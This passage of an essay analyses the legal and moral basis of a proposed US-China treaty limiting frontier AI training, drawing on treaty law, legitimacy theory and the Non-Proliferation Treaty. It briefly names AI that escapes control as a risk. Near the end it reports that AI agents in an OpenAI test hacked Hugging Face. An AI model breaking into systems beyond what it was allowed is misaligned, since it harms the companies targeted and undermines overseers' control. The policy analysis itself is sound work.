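He examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None named specific conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly provided for a state that wanted to leave early. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty allowed any member to end it for everyone after a minimum term by giving two years' notice, without having to give a reason, and Japan used this provision.

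His ratings of the main options show why negotiators would find the choice hard.

| Basis for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
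| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate test, but experts disagree about it. A panel might ask whether researchers can fully explain a model's outputs, or whether paid testers can still make it produce dangerous material, but Finke doesn't think either would be enough alone. An incident count is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

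Finke therefore recommends postponing the question. The limit would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The parties would have to accept these conditions, which would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If the parties couldn't agree in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

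This gives the experts time to learn, but it makes the result of a deadlock important. Finke's agreement expires after five years unless extended, so a state that wants to resume training can refuse every proposal and extension. Under the MIRI draft, a deadlock leaves the limit in place. States that fear superintelligence should prefer the MIRI rule, though it may make a hesitant government less willing to sign.

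### Leaving early

If a treaty has no exit clause, Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties make it hard to leave without everyone's consent. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, but this seldom succeeds. Hungary tried it in the 1990s to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia on damming the Danube, citing the fall of communism, the project's poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, partly because the parties could have foreseen advances in environmental knowledge.

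Finke thinks the most likely case for Article 62 is that a country outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But the article excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and they could hardly claim that this one was unforeseen. The MIRI draft restricts chip sales to outsiders because of that danger. A state worried about an outsider would therefore need an exit clause instead of relying on Article 62.

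Finke would let a state leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He imagines an outsider that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. He thinks members should be free to train again before the data centre is finished, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Four months' notice would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the exit clause.

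His reasoning is about protecting the members against an outsider, but B also needs protection against A. If A prepares in secret for months and then gives notice, B has only four months to respond. The MIRI draft's twelve months are safer in that case, though they could leave both states waiting while an outsider overtakes them. A treaty could keep the longer period and let the members agree to lift the limit sooner if a real outsider appeared.

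Exit clauses also raise the question of who decides whether a state has used them properly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, since only one day of the old notice remained. Finke reports that North Korea blamed hostile American policy and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

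Other governments argued that a suspended notice could not simply restart, and that North Korea was still responsible for violations it had committed as a member. The United States still considers North Korea in breach of the treaty. At a members' meeting in spring 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that the delegates did not have to decide whether the country was still a member. A clearer clause would have settled how a suspended notice works, but it would probably not have stopped North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

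### Whether the details must come first

Manheim, who proposed the public agreement on punishing defectors, thinks countries that largely share a clear goal can work out strong rules during treaty talks and correct them later. He disagrees with critics who sometimes say that governments can't negotiate an AI treaty until someone works out what it would require. He contrasts the nuclear treaties, which dealt with one part of a shared danger at a time, with the recent pandemic treaty, whose negotiators never agreed on its purpose and ended up with few real commitments. For AI, he thinks the goal is clear enough: nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe.

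He is right that missing details are a poor reason to refuse to talk. The ozone negotiators left the binding limits to a later protocol. But his nuclear example shows that a shared goal may not be enough. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to rid the world of atomic weapons, but they disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first and whether a veto should apply to punishment. More than twenty years passed before they signed a treaty against the weapons' spread.

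Details also determine who gains. A high limit might let the leading state keep its advantage, while a low one might freeze the follower in second place. The word Washington and Beijing are most likely to disagree on is "safe". Manheim expects that when developers find a way around the rules, someone will tell them to stop and then update the rules. That could work if the treaty names who that is and both governments have agreed to heed them. Leaving the numerical limits for later is safer than leaving out a procedure for changing them.

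In November 2026, the international lawyers Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Their follow-up, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, proposes verifiable, reportable and independently auditable constraints on how developers build and deploy frontier systems.

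Covering deployment as well as training would help with the efficient model that A's company trained under the limit. Inspectors can't reliably predict before training what a model will do, but they can test the finished model before it is deployed. An independent auditor could also establish the facts, so that A and B wouldn't have to take each other's word. The two governments would still have to agree in advance on what the auditor is looking for. An auditor can accurately report that a model can break into most of the computer networks it is tested on, but someone must already have the authority to decide whether A may deploy it.

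## By what right an AI agreement would bind

States A and B could write into their treaty that an auditor or a joint council decides which models a company may deploy. That would give that body formal power, but it would not settle whether anyone ought to obey it. The answer may differ for A's government, for a voter in B who opposed the treaty, and for the people of a third state, C, whom nobody consulted.

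*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) separates two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. A normatively legitimate institution gives people a reason to comply even with rules they dislike, as a club's rules do for a member who has agreed to follow them. An AI council would need this kind of authority, because its members will sometimes think it has set the limit in the wrong place. Buchanan and Keohane don't require an institution to be fully just, because people disagree too much about justice and need working institutions to make progress towards it.

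### Consent

The obvious reason A should obey is that it agreed to. Franck's *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* traces this answer to the social contract. John Locke held that people are naturally free and equal, so only their own agreement can put them under a common authority. International lawyers came to describe states the same way. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will".

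One objection is that states often agree under pressure. The law voids a treaty obtained by force, but the governments that drafted this rule in 1969 left out economic pressure and condemned it only in a separate declaration. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak country hardly joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily when staying out would harm it so much. C would be in a similar position under the MIRI draft treaty, which restricts sales of advanced chips to outsiders, and might sign only because it needed chips.

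Another objection is that some governments don't represent their people. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government with no right to rule has no legitimacy to pass on to an institution. They would not require every state's consent, since that would let tyrannies veto valuable institutions. They presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it. China holds no competitive national elections, so on this view its signature would add little to an AI council's right to rule. The council would still need that signature, because a limit that left out one of the two leading developers would achieve little.

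The people who bear a treaty's burdens may also be different from those whose leaders signed it. In *A New Philosophy for International Law*, a 2011 lecture in Buenos Aires, Dworkin raises this problem and adds that calling a treaty a promise does not explain why it binds, because we would still need to know why promises bind.

There is a good explanation of why the agreement would bind A and B, at least. B gave up its own large training programme because A promised to do the same, and it would be wrong for A to take that benefit and then cheat. This holds even after every official who signed has retired, as long as B is still holding back. Consent therefore explains fairly well why the two founders are bound to each other, but it gives C no reason to obey.

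### Fair procedure and good results

Franck thinks consent is historically necessary for a rule's legitimacy but may not be enough. He considers a rule legitimate to the extent that people believe it was made and applied by the "right process". He cites a study by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that Americans obey the law partly because they think the authority behind it has a right to tell them what to do. Franck considers this belief especially important between states, which have few ways of compelling one another.

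He lists four signs of legitimacy. Determinacy means that a rule's requirements are clear. Symbolic validation comes from ceremonies and other signals of authority, such as a formal signing. Coherence means that a rule treats like cases alike, and adherence means that it is connected to accepted rules about how to make law. His example of determinacy is the boundary of the continental shelf. A 1958 convention put it at a depth of 200 metres, or further out wherever a state could exploit the seabed, so the boundary moved as drilling improved. The 1982 convention used measured distances and depths, which made a false claim harder to defend.

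The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations does well on determinacy. The draft does worse on coherence, because either founder can veto an inspection of its own territory, while later members can do so only if they win a seat on the council.

Buchanan and Keohane complain that Franck's earlier work concentrates on rules more than institutions and does not clearly separate what people believe is legitimate from what is legitimate. This matters here because a clear, solemn and consistently applied rule could still be unfair. Franck would answer that legitimacy is only half of fairness, and that the other half, distributive justice, can conflict with it.

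Buchanan and Keohane propose their own tests, which cover both what an institution does and how it works. The more of these tests an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to rule.

| Test | What it requires | How the MIRI draft does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights | Depends mainly on how members use force |
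| Comparative benefit | It does not do much worse than a feasible alternative | Very well if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, badly if it isn't |
| Integrity | Its conduct matches its stated rules and aims | Nobody can tell until it operates |
| Openness | Outsiders can get the information to judge it and can challenge its terms | Poorly |

Openness matters so much to them because outsiders usually can't check directly whether an institution meets the other tests. It is hard to find out whether an institution is breaking its own rules, but easy to notice that it refuses to answer questions about them. They also distinguish accountability in general from accountability to the right people. The World Bank has long answered to its biggest donors, which does little for the people its projects affect. An AI council made up of the United States and China would similarly answer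 to those two governments.

The draft also keeps the detailed results of its model tests secret unless the head of its technical body decides that releasing them would reduce the risk of extinction. The results might help someone build what the treaty forbids, but if they stay secret, C would have to accept a tighter limit without seeing the evidence for it. The council could let independent scientists from other countries read the results in a secure room and publish their conclusions, which would keep most of the details secret.

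Good results don't by themselves give an institution a right to rule. A neighbour who invests your savings without asking has still taken your money, even if the investment does well. The benefits of an AI limit are also in dispute. A government that expects superintelligence to be harmless, or a century away, will see a treaty that deprives it of useful technology and gives it nothing in return. Buchanan and Keohane allow for grim cases in which an institution that fails one of their tests is still legitimate because the alternatives are worse. An AI council would often be tempted to claim this exception for itself.

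### A duty to repair the system of states

Dworkin thought the consent theory had failed and that lawyers should start again from the question of what gives a government the right to rule. His argument appeared in full in a 2013 article, after his death. He argued that part of any government's power comes from the system of separate states, which recognises its borders and keeps others out. Serious defects in that system therefore weaken each government's claim to rule. The system protects rulers who terrorise their people, for example, and makes it very hard for countries to solve prisoner's dilemmas such as climate change. Dworkin concluded that every government has a duty to help mend these defects, for the sake of its own right to govern.

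That duty leaves open which repair a government should support, since several might work. Dworkin therefore added a principle of salience. Once a significant number of states, with a significant share of the world's people, have developed a common code of practice, other states have at least a provisional duty to accept it. The duty holds only if wider acceptance would make both the accepting states and the international order more legitimate. On this view, C could be bound by a limit on AI training that it never signed. In *A Reply to a Reply*, Svantesson defends Dworkin and quotes his observation that international law already binds some states without their consent, which the consent theory can't explain.

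Frontier AI fits the problem Dworkin had in mind, because a disaster in one country could reach all the others. But a pact between only the United States and China would have little salience in his sense. Dworkin suggested that a climate scheme enforceable against every country should require support from most of the UN General Assembly, countries with most of the world's population, most members of the Security Council, and most of its five permanent members. The United States and China are two of 193 states and have about a fifth of the world's people, so they would meet none of these conditions alone. To meet them all, they would need a majority in the General Assembly, at least one more permanent member of the Council, five other Council members, and countries with roughly another 30 percent of humanity.

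The principle also does little to ensure fairness. Suppose the leading states choose a limit because it preserves their lead, but it is still somewhat better than none. C may then have a duty to accept it, even though C is poor, did nothing to create the danger and could have accepted a fairer rule that was equally effective.

Dworkin decides what international law requires by imagining a court with power over every state and asking what it should enforce. No such court exists, as he admits, and governments accept many commitments because it doesn't. If A and B would have refused a limit that a world court could enforce, it is strange to interpret their agreement as though such a court could enforce it. Lefkowitz (2024), in *A new philosophy for international legal skepticism?*, points out that for Dworkin a coercive government is a legal one only if it respects a rule of law that treats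 everyone under it with equal concern and respect, which requires a particular kind of institution. If the world lacks such institutions, Dworkin's argument may revive the doubts about international law that he hoped to remove.

### States that never signed

The law of treaties demands much less of C than Dworkin does. Under Article 34 of the United Nations convention on treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent. C takes on a duty only if the parties meant to impose it and C expressly accepts it in writing. If A and B promise C a right, such as the use of their medical AI systems, the law presumes that C accepts. They can't take the right away without C's agreement if they meant it to be permanent. A separate convention of 1986 applies almost the same rule to treaties made by international organisations. A recent commentary, *1986 Vienna Convention.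 Article 34* (2025), calls the rule a fundamental principle and reports that the convention's drafters argued mostly over its consequences and exceptions.

A limit on training could still bind C by becoming customary law, but that would require widespread practice among states. The Security Council would be quicker, since it can give orders to every UN member, as it did over weapons of mass destruction. The United States and China hold two of the Council's five vetoes. If Russia, Britain and France didn't use theirs, nine votes out of fifteen could extend a limit to every UN member. C would have consented only by joining the UN, perhaps in 1960, and agreeing then to accept the Council's later decisions.

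C could also join the treaty and supply staff to the division that controls research, but the founders could then change its duties without its vote. Under Article 40 of the UN convention, every party may normally take part in deciding on an amendment, and an amendment doesn't bind a party that rejects it. The MIRI draft instead requires only a consensus of its Executive Council, which may never include any state except the United States and China.

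### Force against an outsider

Suppose C stays out of the agreement, buys chips on the black market and starts a project that A and B believe will produce superintelligence. The MIRI draft requires its members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against such projects, and as a last resort it lets a member attack the data centre.

Between members, a clause like this might count as consent given in advance. The African Union's founding treaty similarly allows the union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can withdraw such consent when an attack is imminent. But C has not consented, and A and B can't give themselves a right to bomb C by making an agreement with each other.

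Any right to use force to uphold an AI agreement would have to come from the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of any state. The Charter makes exceptions for force that the Security Council authorises and, in Article 51, for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

The best case for A and B relies on self-defence. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. They often cite Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state. In the 1840s, after British forces had destroyed the steamer *Caroline*, he said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". In an ordinary war, a country that waits until the last moment can still fight. If C's project produced a system that nobody could control, it might then be too late for anyone to respond.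 A and B could therefore argue that a threat is imminent when the last chance to stop it is about to pass. They could add that the Charter was written to save future generations from war and can't have been meant to make governments wait for extinction.

There are several good replies. C is not planning to attack anyone, and its scientists may only want to cure diseases. A laboratory accident, however terrible, is not an armed attack. States have also rejected a similar argument. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed would make nuclear weapons, and said this was self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

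The argument would also justify attacks on A and B. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what would happen if the United States got far ahead in AI. Rival governments might fear for their countries' survival and be tempted to strike first, even if the overwhelming advantage they feared was technically impossible. If a sincere fear of another state's AI were enough to justify self-defence, those governments could lawfully bomb American data centres now.

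The treaty itself could not solve this problem either, because the UN Charter and peremptory norms both override it, and most lawyers consider the ban on aggression a peremptory norm. A state that breaks a rule of international law can plead necessity if breaking it was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. But the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility exclude that plea for breaches of peremptory norms.

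The case against is stronger. Without the Security Council's approval, bombing C would very probably be illegal, even if the attack were carried out carefully. MIRI cites Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers the Council's powers, as a precedent for lawful military action. The comparison is imperfect because Chapter VII leaves the decision to the Council. The MIRI draft lists an appeal to the Council as one of several measures a member might take, and lets a single state use force without making that appeal.

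Requiring the Council's approval would fix this legal defect, but it would also let Russia, for instance, protect C with a veto. A and B might then decide to break the law openly and defend their reasons afterwards. Dworkin recalls that Franck took this view of NATO's 1999 bombing over Kosovo, calling it illegal but morally required, a kind of international civil disobedience. Dworkin thought the idea very dangerous and preferred to reinterpret the Charter so that the General Assembly could authorise force to stop a genocide when the Council was deadlocked. Even then, he wanted the International Court of Justice to confirm that the target government was committing crimes against humanity. His procedure would require agreement from far more parties than the two governments in the MIRI draft's council.

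Most peaceful pressure on C raises no such problem. For example, A and B have no duty to supply C with chips unless they have promised to in a trade agreement, and those agreements commonly have exceptions for national security.

### The nuclear bargain

MIRI modelled its main prohibition on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which is openly unequal. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, those members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the five still have their weapons. India never joined, and its officials have called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a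 treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

Yet nearly every country joined the 1968 treaty, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A country without nuclear weapons may resent the privileges of the five recognised nuclear states and still prefer that its neighbours have no nuclear weapons either. By Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit, that counts strongly in the treaty's favour.

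The MIRI draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect. It forbids the United States and China to build superintelligence just as it forbids everyone else, so it has no equivalent of the treaty's five permitted nuclear arsenals. But the founders would keep the best existing models, the most chips and the engineers who know how to use them. They would also decide when to lift the limit, and if they ever did, they would start the next race ahead of everyone else.

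Many governments care more about getting AI than about restraining it. The London think tank Chatham House points out that most developing countries have no frontier AI of their own and depend on American or Chinese technology, so they put access to computing power and data ahead of regulation. Richer countries other than the United States and China also worry about losing access, which has made them less willing to accept strict rules. Chatham House estimates that the United States and China together spend more on AI than the rest of the world.

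For these countries, an AI treaty without a promise of access would resemble the nuclear treaty without its promise of peaceful technology. The founders could offer them a share of the monitored computing, guaranteed use of medical and scientific systems, and some seats on the council. But if the council still decided by consensus, each new seat would add a veto. It might be better to let other members vote on how to share the benefits, and to leave urgent decisions about dangerous training runs to a smaller group that had to publish its reasons.

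### What leaders asked for in September 2026

Governments were far from agreeing on any of this at the annual opening of the UN General Assembly. On 21 September the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. The same day, 22 governments led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. On 22 September Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

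In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing but thought they lacked practical solutions. He leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. He wants every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt work on systems that improve themselves, and bar companies that ignore basic safety requirements from its market.

The Finnish and Norwegian declaration has more states behind it than a pact between A and B would, but 22 countries are still a small minority. It is also a general statement about human control, which is hardly a code of practice in Dworkin's sense. Despite his refusal, Trump agreed to an AI channel with China the same month, so he may object less to promises between two governments than to institutions that include everyone. Aguirre's list avoids the question of who may bind C, because each country would act under its own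 law, and C has every right to decide what companies may sell to its citizens. The weakness is that C's market may be too small for a company to care about losing it.

### Who may commit a country

People inside A may also ask what right their government had to sign. American presidents make most international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for a treaty. Some rest on a statute passed by both houses of Congress, and others on the president's own powers. In 1981, for example, the Supreme Court upheld most of the president's actions to carry out the agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis.

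B can rely on an American signature without first studying American constitutional law. Under Article 46 of the UN convention, a state can't escape a treaty by showing that its officials broke domestic rules on who may make one, unless the rule was fundamentally important and the violation would have been obvious to any state acting in good faith. Presidents sign executive agreements so often that B could rarely be expected to spot a violation. The United States might therefore be bound internationally by an agreement that its own courts would call unconstitutional.

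Congress has tried to prevent this for arms control with a 1961 statute, which says that the executive may not commit the country to limit its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with authority from further legislation. Congress used legislation in 1972, when both houses approved the freeze on Soviet and American missile launchers by an ordinary vote. The statute doesn't mention AI, and lawyers could dispute whether a training run is a weapon, but a limit that covered military laboratories would come very close to what Congress meant the statute to cover.

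A president who was short of votes might be tempted to sign alone. He could bind the country internationally but would struggle to make a private company stop training. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president could not, acting alone, make a treaty obligation binding on state courts when Congress had not implemented it. An AI limit would probably need legislation in any case, so both houses would have to vote on it. Because House seats follow population, while the Senate gives Wyoming the same weight as California, passage by both houses may give the limit a better democratic claim than approval by two-thirds of the Senate would.

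### Why people resent treaties more than constitutions

The next election may produce a majority in A that wants to train larger models, and the agreement would stand in its way. A constitution also obstructs later majorities, and most people accept that. They are more suspicious of treaties partly just because constitutions are more familiar. A constitution is old, schools teach it, and it gives the voters it frustrates their right to vote. The main benefit of an AI limit would be to prevent a disaster, and nobody can see a disaster that didn't happen. The companies it held back, however, could say exactly what it had cost them.

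In American law, a treaty restrains a new majority less than the Constitution does. If Congress passes a statute that conflicts with an earlier treaty, the courts apply the statute, which they would not do if it conflicted with the Constitution. The country is still in breach of its obligations to its treaty partners.

Some of the resentment is justified. People who dislike a constitutional rule can try to persuade their fellow citizens to change it, but someone in A who wants to raise the training limit without leaving the treaty must also persuade B's government, and can't vote in B. This would matter more for a training limit, which experts expect to revise, than for a border, which is meant to be permanent.

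The objection that a treaty binds later majorities also counts against building superintelligence. Voters can repeal a limit on training or leave the treaty that contains it. But they may be unable to reverse a decision to build a system that escapes control, and if the worst forecasts are right, nobody will be alive to try. A government that builds such a system could therefore bind its successors far more tightly than one that signs the treaty. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary, but it gives supporters of self-government who take the danger seriously a reason to favour the limit.

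Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties behind an international institution, so that its authority rests on current consent. The MIRI draft already provides for a review every three years, and its members could ask their legislatures to vote then on reaffirming the agreement. But each vote would also be an opportunity to back out. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. B would be safer if the limit stayed in force until A's legislature had voted to leave and the full notice period had passed.
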